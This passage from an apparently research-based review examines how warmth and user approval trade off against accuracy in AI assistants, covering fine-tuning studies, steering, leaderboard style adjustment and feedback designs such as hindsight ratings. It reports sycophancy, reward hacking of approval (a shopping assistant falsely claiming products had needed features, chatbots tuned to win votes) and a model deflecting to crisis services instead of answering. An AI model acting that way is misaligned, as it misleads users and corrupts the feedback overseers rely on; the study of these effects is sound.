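This result seems to conflict with those for the cold models. If training on these conversations harms any model, the cold versions should also have lost accuracy, but they mostly didn't. One possible explanation is that small models lose accuracy after almost any heavy retraining, while larger ones lose it only when the new replies are warm. Shi and colleagues' models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models, and their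 one model that lost general knowledge had 8 billion parameters.

The format of the tests may also matter. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. A warm model might pick the right option from a list but still answer less clearly when it writes to a worried person. That would also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models scored normally on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the larger models on unchanged replies and then ask them open questions.

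Shi and colleagues also did warm training on a smaller set of 4,803 examples, which they chose to resemble their test tasks. Accuracy on the same three question sets then fell by only about half a point on average. This suggests that training for warmth can leave accuracy nearly unchanged, although practice on similar questions may have masked some of the loss.

The same warm training hurt honesty more than knowledge. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, scores fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with warmth only for emotional support, all three models scored higher than their uniformly warm counterparts. But this measure is erratic, since warm training on the general conversations had raised the second model's score from 31% to 65%.

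The two teams also disagree about whether warm models lose more accuracy when users express emotion. Shi and colleagues surrounded questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks and found no consistent sign that warm models lost more accuracy than the originals. On difficult medical questions, one original model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%.

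Shi and colleagues show that researchers shouldn't blame warmth for every error that follows warm training. But they don't show that something else caused the larger models' errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues have the better evidence on those.

### Changing the tone without the agreement

Companies can also make an assistant warmer with written instructions instead of retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than retraining did, though one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users guessed wrongly. The effect depends largely on what the instructions ask for. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they asked it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, its trivia score was the highest they recorded across eight sets of instructions.

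Newer models can apparently follow such instructions in long conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2026 talk with simulated users who pressed them for agreement over five rounds. In one scenario, a team leader is angry about a colleague's missed deadline and insists that it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the anger and says that the missed deadline alone doesn't prove intent. An AI judge scored these two parts separately, so a model could fail by giving in or by ignoring the person's feelings.

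With standard instructions, the models often gave in and were rarely cold. Instructions to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but much colder. In a third set of instructions, the researchers asked four of the models to hold their position and also recognise what the user had shared. The table shows two of the four.

| Model and instructions | Failed by being sycophantic | Failed to respond properly to feelings |
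|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both aims | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Most of the sycophancy disappeared without any loss of warmth. But all four models were still 5 to 18 points more sycophantic than under the accuracy instructions, so some conflict between warmth and accuracy remained. In a smaller test, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models colder.

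Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted their third set of instructions until it scored well on their own rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also measured sycophancy, not accuracy on factual questions, and a model that refuses to flatter a team leader can still be wrong about employment law.

Other researchers have looked for the link between warmth and sycophancy inside the model. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over warm replies and subtract the average for cold ones to get a direction that represents warmth. Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers while it runs makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. Researchers call this steering, and it also works for sycophancy.

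The difficulty is that the sycophancy and warmth directions overlap. If each has a length of 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, moving the model one unit away from sycophancy also moves it 0.6 units away from warmth.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested how steering affects sycophancy and warmth in Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Given two answers to choose from, the unsteered model picked the sycophantic one 85% of the time and, on a separate set of questions, the warm one 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy reduced sycophantic choices to 46%, but also reduced warm ones to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth at the same time resulted in 51.5% sycophantic choices and 30% warm ones. Correcting for the overlap between sycophancy and warmth raised warm choices to 43% with no increase in sycophancy.

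So the correction recovered only part of the lost warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues think that some warmth is inherently tied to sycophancy. The remaining loss could also come from the examples they used to define warmth, because language models wrote them and may have made the warm answers too agreeable.

There seems to be more than one way to steer a model away from sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models with ready-made directions for critical roles such as a sceptic. The best of these achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction did, even though they were almost at right angles to it. A direction that barely overlaps with sycophancy might also overlap less with warmth, though a model that acts like a sceptic could easily be cold.

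### Do users accept disagreement when it is kind?

Disagreeing kindly solves the problem only if users tolerate the disagreement. The experiments suggest that kindness helps a little with trust but doesn't make disagreement welcome.

In Sun's experiment on self-driving cars, participants were more irritated and looked for more faults when the chatbot kept giving both sides than when it started agreeing with them (2.75 against 2.09 on the scale for this reaction). A complimentary chatbot made no detectable difference to this reaction compared with a neutral one. Giving both sides is milder than outright disagreement, which might annoy people more.

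Cheng and colleagues tested something closer to real criticism, because their disapproving adviser told participants that they had behaved badly. The criticism was about as effective in a warm style as in a neutral one, with no detectable difference in how strongly participants believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

However, a warm style may have reduced the critic's disadvantage. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants trusted the affirming adviser's integrity more than the critic's by 0.61 points, and that a warm style reduced this advantage by 0.63, apparently eliminating it. Participants were also more willing to return to the affirming adviser, by 0.83 points, and a warm style reduced that advantage by 0.57. Both reductions were barely significant, and the one for willingness to return was not reliable in the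 published analysis.

A general instruction to be polite probably isn't enough, since Naveed and Fain's objective assistant had one and participants still rated it the least respectful. The instructions that worked for Pulipaka and colleagues were more specific, telling the model to respond to what the user had said about their own situation. But an AI judge scored those conversations, so the scores don't show whether people would have liked the replies.

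### When warmth is worth having

There is a good case for warmth even if it makes an assistant less accurate. People may say more when they feel at ease, just as surgeons in tense pairs seem to hold back from each other. A man who is embarrassed about his drinking may not mention it to an assistant that sounds judgemental, and then its advice about his medicine will be wrong however accurate the model is.

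Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time when users tell it everything and 70% of the time when they leave something out. If half of users leave something out, the assistant is right 80% of the time overall. Suppose a warm version is 7 points less accurate in both situations. It will still do better overall if more than 85% of its users tell it everything.

Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of benefit, because they took their questions from existing tests and gave the same ones to the warm and original models. In Sun's study, participants felt a stronger sense of human contact with a complimentary chatbot than with a neutral one (4.10 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale). That might make people more forthcoming, but Sun didn't measure what they disclosed.

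Warmth may also help people follow good advice. Satisfied patients are more likely to do what their doctors recommend. The best measured evidence for chatbots comes from Yazan and colleagues, whose participants were somewhat more inclined to accept correct answers from a warm chatbot, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* were also more willing to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice, but that study varied the assistant's agreement with users, not its tone.

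Warmth can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as it seems to have done in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. If warmth persuades people equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, its value depends on how accurate the assistant is and how much harm an error does.

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a correct one does good. Getting users to follow a few more answers of both kinds then helps only if:

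a > h × (1 − a), which means a > h/(1 + h)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, an assistant has to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. That threshold rises to about 83% if an error is five times as bad, and about 95% if it is twenty times as bad. By this standard, a charming manner is useful in an assistant that suggests recipes but dangerous in one that gives drug doses, unless it almost never gets the doses wrong.

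This calculation assumes users are equally easy to persuade of right and wrong answers. In practice they catch some errors, and warmth may or may not interfere with that. The next table compares a plain assistant with three warm ones, using invented numbers for 100 answers. Users of the plain assistant follow 60% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Users of all three warm assistants follow 70% of the correct answers. In the last row, users can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones, so they follow 70% of the wrong ones too.

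| Assistant | Correct answers | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Net benefit if errors are as harmful as correct answers are useful | Net benefit if errors are five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 54 | 3 | 51 | 39 |
| Warm, at no cost | 90 | 63 | 3 | 60 | 48 |
| Warm, less accurate | 83 | 58 | 5 | 53 | 33 |
| Warm, errors harder to notice | 90 | 63 | 7 | 56 | 28 |

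When errors are cheap, all three warm assistants beat the plain one. When errors are expensive, only the one whose warmth costs nothing does.

There is some evidence for each kind of warmth. Shi and colleagues trained models on suitable examples and made them warmer with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on factual knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models are the clearest case of warmth that reduces accuracy. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot comes closest to the last row, because its answers stayed the same and only the users' response to them changed. However, warmth may have made those users more trusting in general.

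A company can test for a loss of accuracy without users by giving the same questions to a warm and a plain version of its assistant. Preferably, some questions would express sadness and some would include a wrong guess. This test can't detect the last problem, because both versions would get the same score. To detect that, the company would have to watch which wrong answers people accept.

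## Which feedback designs separate liking from competence?

A company can't tell from votes alone which wrong answers people accept, because a vote doesn't record whether the answer was right. To separate liking from competence, the company also needs a second question, a controlled change of tone, the eventual outcome, or a correct answer worked out in advance. Some of these take almost no work, and others take hundreds of hours of expert time.

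### Separate questions for manner and correctness

The simplest change is to have users rate how pleasant an answer was to read and how likely it is to be correct, instead of giving one thumbs-up. The company can then train a reward model that predicts each rating separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models of this kind, with one score for correctness and others for qualities such as readability.

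If liking is only a taste, two questions are enough. A tenant who enjoys the warm assistant but doubts its reading of her lease can give it 5 for manner and 2 for correctness. If she infers competence from warmth, however, the halo effect carries over into her second rating:

rated correctness = how correct the answer looks + h × how pleasant it is

Here h is the strength of the halo. If h is 0.3, an answer that is three points more pleasant gains 0.9 unearned points for correctness.

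The evidence on how well people separate liking from competence is mixed. The Air Force students favoured professors whose students later struggled, even though a separate question asked about learning. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective assistant lower on trust as well as on respect and satisfaction. But the sycophantic assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* scored higher on emotional support and not on information, so users can sometimes distinguish how supportive an assistant is from how informative it is.

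A company can add a second question at little cost, but answering it takes users more effort. Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, and they would probably fill in a form even less often.

To measure the halo effect h, the company needs two answers with the same content and different tones. It can't just subtract the halo from ordinary ratings afterwards, because pleasant answers that get higher ratings for correctness may really be correct more often.

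### Right and wrong answers in warm and plain tones

In a crossed comparison, researchers take questions with known answers and write four responses to each: right and warm, right and plain, wrong and warm, and wrong and plain. They show each rater two of the four.

Suppose that when two answers are equally correct, the warm one beats the plain one 65% of the time, and that when two answers have the same tone, the right one beats the wrong one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share of votes into a lead in score:

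lead = ln(share / (1 − share))

If raters choose the warmer of two equally correct answers 65% of the time, warmth adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If they choose the correct answer 60% of the time when tone is equal, correctness adds ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A warm, wrong answer then leads a plain, correct one by 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 and gets about 55% of the votes. A model trained on these votes would learn to favor the warm, wrong answer, even though the raters prefer correct answers when tone is equal.

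If the raters get the relevant textbook page and the right answer's share rises from 60% to 85%, correctness is worth 1.73, and the warm, wrong answer scores 1.12 lower than the right one.

| Comparison | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Warm against plain, equally correct | 65% | 65% |
| Right against wrong, same tone | 60% | 85% |
| Warm and wrong against plain and right | 55% | 25% |
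| Warm and right against plain and wrong | 74% | 91% |

The top row assumes that checking doesn't change how much raters value warmth, as it shouldn't if warmth is only a taste. If raters were treating warmth as a sign of correctness, its advantage should shrink once they know that both answers are right. A fall from 65% to 55% would mean that about two-thirds of the lead came from inferring correctness. This design separates the two explanations more directly than any other.

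The example also assumes that the leads for warmth and correctness add up, which the researchers can test. If the warm, wrong answer won 65% of the votes instead of the predicted 55%, warmth would have a larger effect when the answer is wrong, perhaps because it distracts readers from the mistake.

Liu and colleagues used a crossed design to test nearly 40 reward models, varying length and formatting instead of warmth. They collected right and wrong answers to 1,327 questions, with most of the answers written by GPT-4o. Each answer came in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings, bold type and lists. They paired every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one, giving nine pairings per question. One of the best reward models scored the right answer higher 70.1% of the time on average. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, leading models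 did so only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

In one of their examples, a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the longer, wrong version to the correct one about 54% of the time.

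These are 2024 models, so the percentages are out of date, but the design is still in use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same nine pairings to find and reduce style bias in reward models.

Yazan and colleagues built the closest equivalent for testing warmth with human users. They generated a right and a wrong neutral answer to each of their six questions, had the warm chatbot rewrite both, and trimmed words and links so that right and wrong answers had a similar structure. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Even the "neutral" chatbot therefore seemed fairly warm, and the experiment may understate the effect of a plain tone. Each participant saw only one tone, so the study measured which answers people accepted, not which they would have voted for.

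Crossed comparisons take a lot of work. Somebody has to write and verify the answers, and researchers need about 800 votes on a given kind of pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 55% from an even split. Rewriting an answer can also change its content. A warm version of "you will owe the rent until June" may soften it to "you might owe some rent", and a short version of a wrong answer may leave out the mistake. Errors that researchers plant may be easier to notice than the ones an assistant makes by itself.

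The four answers separate tone from correctness, but they leave out agreement. Whether an answer agrees with a rater depends on what that rater believes, so the researchers also have to ask raters what they think before showing them any answers. They can then compare raters who started out wrong with those who started out right. Naveed and Fain likewise suggest studying accuracy, agreement and style within the same conversation.

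### Adjusting public votes for style

Companies and public rankings already have millions of votes on answers that nobody wrote in matching versions. Statistical adjustment tries to estimate from those votes what would have happened if the answers had been equally long and equally decorated. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × (style of A − style of B)

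The same regression estimates the models' strengths and the effect of style, g. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, g is positive, and a model that wins mainly with long answers gets a lower strength estimate.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this to Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then simply Arena. It measured length as a proportion, dividing the difference between two answers by their sum, so that a gap of 20 words counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. Length turned out to matter most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. One unit of extra length on this scale would give an answer about 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. The adjustment moved several well-known models:

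| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS warned against reading the new ranking as the true order of competence, because an answer with step-by-step reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right. Adjusting for length then takes away credit the model deserved.

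Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, checked whether adjusted rankings track competence better and found that neither of their adjusted rankings agreed better overall with tests that don't depend on votes. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live ranking, which makes its own adjustment, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th, and both moves look plausible. For the 38 models in the study that also appear in a broad index of capabilities, the correlation with the index was .72 before adjustment, .70 after adjusting for formatting and .64 after the full adjustment.

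The researchers couldn't rule out that adjusting for formatting helps or hurts slightly, and the index doesn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Adjustment clearly changes what a ranking measures, but there is no good evidence that it brings the ranking closer to measuring competence. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. They write that someone has to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed (a crossed comparison) to find out whether formatting is a bias or part of quality.

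Presentation may also have counted for more in their votes when answers were hard to judge. When an answer had one standard deviation more bold type than its rival, its odds of winning were 44% higher on law questions and 64% higher on politics, compared with 15% on education and 17% on business. This pattern would fit readers who take neat formatting as a sign of competence. But the estimates for single topics are rough, and business questions, where the effect was small, aren't easy to check either.

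In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adjusted for emoji and tone, which are closer to likeability than length and bold type are. A language model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When the regression also included length, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral) compared with 0.238 for length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 were among the models that fell after the adjustment.

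That version of Llama 4 had just caused a dispute. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Meta released the model family, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. LMArena objected that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the public version, it placed 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

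The gap between second and 32nd shows how far a company can raise a model's rank by tuning it for votes, but not how much of the gap came from likeability, since the two versions may also have differed in answer quality.

A company can also gain by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accuses the Arena of allowing this through undisclosed private tests. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The best of the ten will look about 15 points better than it is, and adjusting for style won't remove the error. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's factual claims. For example, it puts the share of open models on the ranking at 40.9%, not 8.8%.

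Adjustment has a more basic limit, because style variables don't measure agreement with the user. LMArena told its tone classifier to ignore the user's messages, so it would label "Good news, a month's notice is enough" as friendly whether or not the tenant hoped to hear it, and whether or not it is true. It would give the same label to a friendly answer that corrected her.

Adding a measure of agreement to the regression, such as the seven-point scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, would penalise accurate models as well as sycophantic ones. Suppose users are right in 70% of their messages. A perfectly accurate model then agrees with them 70% of the time, a sycophantic one 100% and a contrary one perhaps 40%. Adjusting for agreement would therefore mark down the accurate model relative to the contrary one. Penalising only the agreement that users didn't deserve would require data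 on when they were right, which the votes don't contain.

Rankings have started to use more than votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) introduces a ranking of AI agents based partly on what people do during a task, such as downloading the finished file or asking the agent to try again. Such measures have faults too. One originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user had corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

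### Rating after the outcome

When a user rates an answer on the spot, she is predicting how useful it will be, and the assistant can influence that prediction. If it falsely tells her that a television has a certain feature, she expects to enjoy the television and rates the assistant highly. She gives a hindsight rating after she has seen what happened, so the false claim no longer raises the rating.

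Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them. In its main task, only a shopping assistant could see the features of three products. A language model playing the customer asked the assistant questions and then decided what to buy, if anything. In the usual procedure, the customer then rated the assistant, but in the new one, the customer first learned whether the purchase met its requirements.

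Liang and colleagues scored the result separately from the ratings. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers became more satisfied but their results got worse, until the average fell below zero. Training with hindsight improved both satisfaction and results. In one case, no available television had the resolution the customer needed. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

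They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
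| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants about equally good. When users rated them again in hindsight, the two assistants' ratings differed by more than a point, and the people who had used the better assistant hardly changed their ratings.

This is the strongest direct evidence for any of these designs, but the task was unusually favourable. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, the product either had the feature or didn't, and they found out immediately. Users who learn the outcome also may not hold the assistant responsible, as the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* showed.

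The shopping assistant's false optimism about products is also only one way to be likeable. On a separate test of how often a model bends to the user's preferences, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%. So training with hindsight made the assistant more honest about products but only slightly less sycophantic in general. Hindsight also can't remove users' taste for warmth from their ratings, because a user may give a charming assistant an extra point even after a bad result.

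Simulation is harder outside a shop. To simulate what happens after the tenant gives a month's notice, the model has to interpret the lease correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is still useful, because the assistant can't persuade it that the outcome will be better, as it can a customer. Using a simulator removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't correct an error that the assistant and the simulator share. If both wrongly treat a month's notice as enough, the simulated landlord will accept it and the advice will earn a high rating.

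Using real outcomes avoids that problem but creates others. Suppose good advice works out 80% of the time and poor advice 60%. If one person follows each, the person with the good advice does better in 32% of cases, worse in 12%, and the same in the remaining 56%. The company therefore needs many outcomes to tell which advice is better. It also has to reach people months later, when the dissatisfied ones may have left. And it learns nothing from some outcomes, such as the tenant's if no dispute arises.

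### Questions with known answers, and expert audits

A company can also test the raters by mixing in questions whose answers it knows and counting how often people choose correctly. Unlike an adjustment for style, this directly measures whether people vote for correct answers, at least on those questions.

How much a test with known wrong answers reveals about voters depends on how tempting those answers are. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected votes at a conference and online, and included some comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, and later 161 of 167. Such checks catch bots and people who click without reading, but they can't show whether an attentive voter would notice that a fluent, friendly answer misreads a lease. A test of that should use wrong answers that a real assistant gave and real users believed, preferably in both a warm and a plain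 version.

A few questions with known answers can't measure an individual rater's accuracy very well. Someone who gets 15 out of 20 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Pooling results across raters is more useful. If the pooled votes favored the correct answer on 85% of cooking questions but only 55% of legal ones, the company would know to distrust the legal votes.

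Questions with known answers also go out of date. Yazan and colleagues planned to take theirs from a public collection in which voters had judged both models' answers bad, but newer models could answer most of them, so the team wrote five of its six questions itself. Soon after the experiment, the correct answer to one changed because Guyana had overtaken Suriname in forest per person.

For questions without a ready answer, the company can pay experts to judge a sample of real conversations. The sample has to be random, because experts who see only conversations that users marked with a thumbs-down will miss the most dangerous errors, the ones users liked.

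*SciArena* (2025), a site where people vote on answers about scientific papers, audited 133 of its community's votes. The auditors judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but debatable, and 12 incorrect. That is an error rate of 9%, but the sample is small, so the true rate could be about 5% to 15%. The auditors judged whether each vote was defensible, which is an easier standard than whether the chosen answer was true. The site's voters also probably know more about their subject than most tenants know about leases.

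The main constraint on an audit is expert time. If 85% of an assistant's answers are correct, an audit of 400 will usually estimate that figure to within 3.5 percentage points. Comparing two versions takes much more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version is right 90% of the time and the other 87%, experts must judge about 1,800 answers from each, which takes about 600 hours at ten minutes an answer. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number of answers needed, but a company that releases updates every few weeks still can't audit every topic each time.

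Charm may influence experts as well, since therapists too preferred language models' answers to other therapists' answers. A company can reduce the problem by having a model rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before the experts see them, as long as someone checks that the advice hasn't changed.

### Help with checking, and rewards for being right

Experts are expensive, so a company might try to help ordinary raters judge answers better. It can show them the source of each claim, a list of possible mistakes, or a second model's answer to the same question. In the crossed example, this kind of help raised the right answer's share from 60% to 85%, though it may achieve less in practice.

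Links alone seem to help little, since few people open them. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions in which searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI and improved their accuracy, but people who had the AI still did worse overall than people who had none. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but careful people may be both more accurate and more likely to ask for a second opinion.

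A second model can also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the second model flags eight of those and nine of the 90 correct ones. A rater who trusts every flag will reject more right answers than wrong ones. If the second model shares many of the assistant's errors, it may flag only four of the wrong answers and still flag nine correct ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are justified. The rater can't easily tell which flags are justified, because the criticism is as hard to check as the original answer. Good writing can also make a criticism persuasive, just as it can an answer.

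The help should therefore be something she can check herself. With a flag that reads "this may be wrong", she has to trust another machine, but if the flag shows the lease's sentence about the length of the term next to the assistant's claim about a month's notice, she can compare the two.

The company can also pay raters for correct judgements. Like the shared pay in the experiments Andrews describes, this gives people a reason to care about competence but doesn't help them recognise it. Yazan and colleagues paid participants a bonus of £0.10 per question for accuracy, and those with the warm chatbot still agreed more with its wrong answers. A larger bonus might have led to more checking. The company also needs to know the right answers to decide whom to pay.

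### When there is no right answer to check

Researchers can test whether an assistant's opinion depends on what the user wants to hear, even when nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, as with a family quarrel or the merits of a poem. They change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the opinion changes.

In one version, Naveed and Fain used paired posts about the same quarrel, and an assistant failed if it found neither side at fault. They also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark about what the user thought of the piece. If the remark made no difference, feedback given with it should be more positive than feedback given without it about half the time.

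| The user's remark | Unmodified model more positive | Objective version more positive |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the work | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the work | 2.2% | 7.1% |

These percentages exclude ties, and another language model judged which feedback was more positive. The unmodified model's feedback almost always followed the user's opinion. With the objective version, praise from the user had fairly little effect, but dislike still made the feedback more negative, which a test for flattery alone would have missed.

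Tests like these are cheap, need no experts and isolate agreeableness, but they can't measure whether the advice is good. An assistant that always blamed the older sister in a quarrel would pass, because it would give both sisters the same verdict. A user's opinion may also be evidence about the work, so a small shift towards it could be reasonable.

### Matching the design to the task

A company can ask separately about manner and correctness on any task, and can adjust for style wherever it already has votes. Which design it should use to measure competence itself depends mainly on when anyone can find out whether the answer was right.

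| When the answer can be checked | Example | Most useful designs | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A sum, a fact in a textbook, code with tests | Known-answer questions, crossed comparisons, help with checking | Faults that the tests don't cover, such as insecure code |
| Later | A recipe, a printer repair, a purchase | Hindsight ratings, with expert audits until the outcomes arrive | Bad luck, misplaced blame, users who never report back |
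| Never by the user, but an expert could | What a lease means, whether a symptom is harmless | Random expert audits, crossed comparisons with answers that experts have marked | Rare errors, and mistakes that experts share |
| Never by anyone | Who was right in a family quarrel, whether a poem is good | Telling the story from both sides, changing the user's stated opinion | Whether the advice was any good |

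## How should approval count in training and release decisions?

A company that scores accuracy and approval separately has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a more popular assistant. If it adds the two scores, enough approval can make up for a lot of errors. If it sets a minimum standard for accuracy, approval counts only among the models that meet it.

### Weighted sums and minimum standards

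Suppose model X has an accuracy of 0.90 and an approval score of 0.50, while model Y has an accuracy of 0.80 and an approval score of 0.90.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.1 × approval | 0.68 | 0.65 | X |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × approval | 0.78 | 0.83 | Y |
| Accuracy of at least 0.88 | Qualifies | Fails | X |

Y ranks above X once the weight on approval passes 0.175, even though neither model has changed. A company could easily pass that point while adjusting its weights for some other reason. A weighted sum also sets no minimum accuracy. With a weight of 0.3 on approval, a model that pleases everyone beats X even if its accuracy is only 0.69.

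That may be acceptable for birthday verses, where a mistake does little harm. For leases or drug doses, a minimum standard makes more sense, but a cutoff of 0.88 treats 0.879 and 0.881 as completely different, although no audit is that precise. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 0.87, on separate samples of 400 answers. Each has a nearly 30% chance of scoring 0.88 or more by luck, so at least one of the ten will almost certainly pass.

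Under a minimum standard, accuracy above the minimum also doesn't affect which model is chosen. If the company always releases the most popular model that qualifies, accuracy may drift down to 0.88 and stay there. The company could prevent this by excluding models below 0.88 and then using a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

### Rewarding approval only when the answer is helpful

A company can apply the same idea to single answers during training. Han and colleagues propose this to stop Meta's chatbot from earning hearts by saying goodbye too soon. In their experiment, the rewards for hearts and helpfulness applied to different sets of prompts, so a reply could earn the first without being helpful. They propose, but have not tested, rewarding a reply for hearts only if it also scores high on helpfulness. "Bye!" would then earn the reward for hearts when a user was leaving, but not when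 the user had just said hello.

The table applies the proposal to three answers to the tenant's question about her lease, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Approval counts only if helpfulness is at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Warm and correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

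The weighted sum ranks the flattering answer above the plain, correct one. If approval counts only when an answer is correct, the flattering answer ranks last, and training still rewards warmth in correct answers.

This works only if the helpfulness score reflects the error. Meta's score predicts annotators' votes, and an annotator may also believe that a month's notice is enough. If the wrong answer scored 0.75 for helpfulness, it would meet the condition and get 0.81, the highest total in the table. A company that has expert-checked answers should base the condition on accuracy instead.

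Han and colleagues also suggest a minimum standard for approval, under which Meta would not release a model if it expected hearts to fall. They would combine this with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the heart score alone mainly measures positive tone. The rule could still block a more accurate model for being blunt. A low minimum that excludes only models users find unpleasant would be easier to defend.

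### Taking agreement out of the reward model

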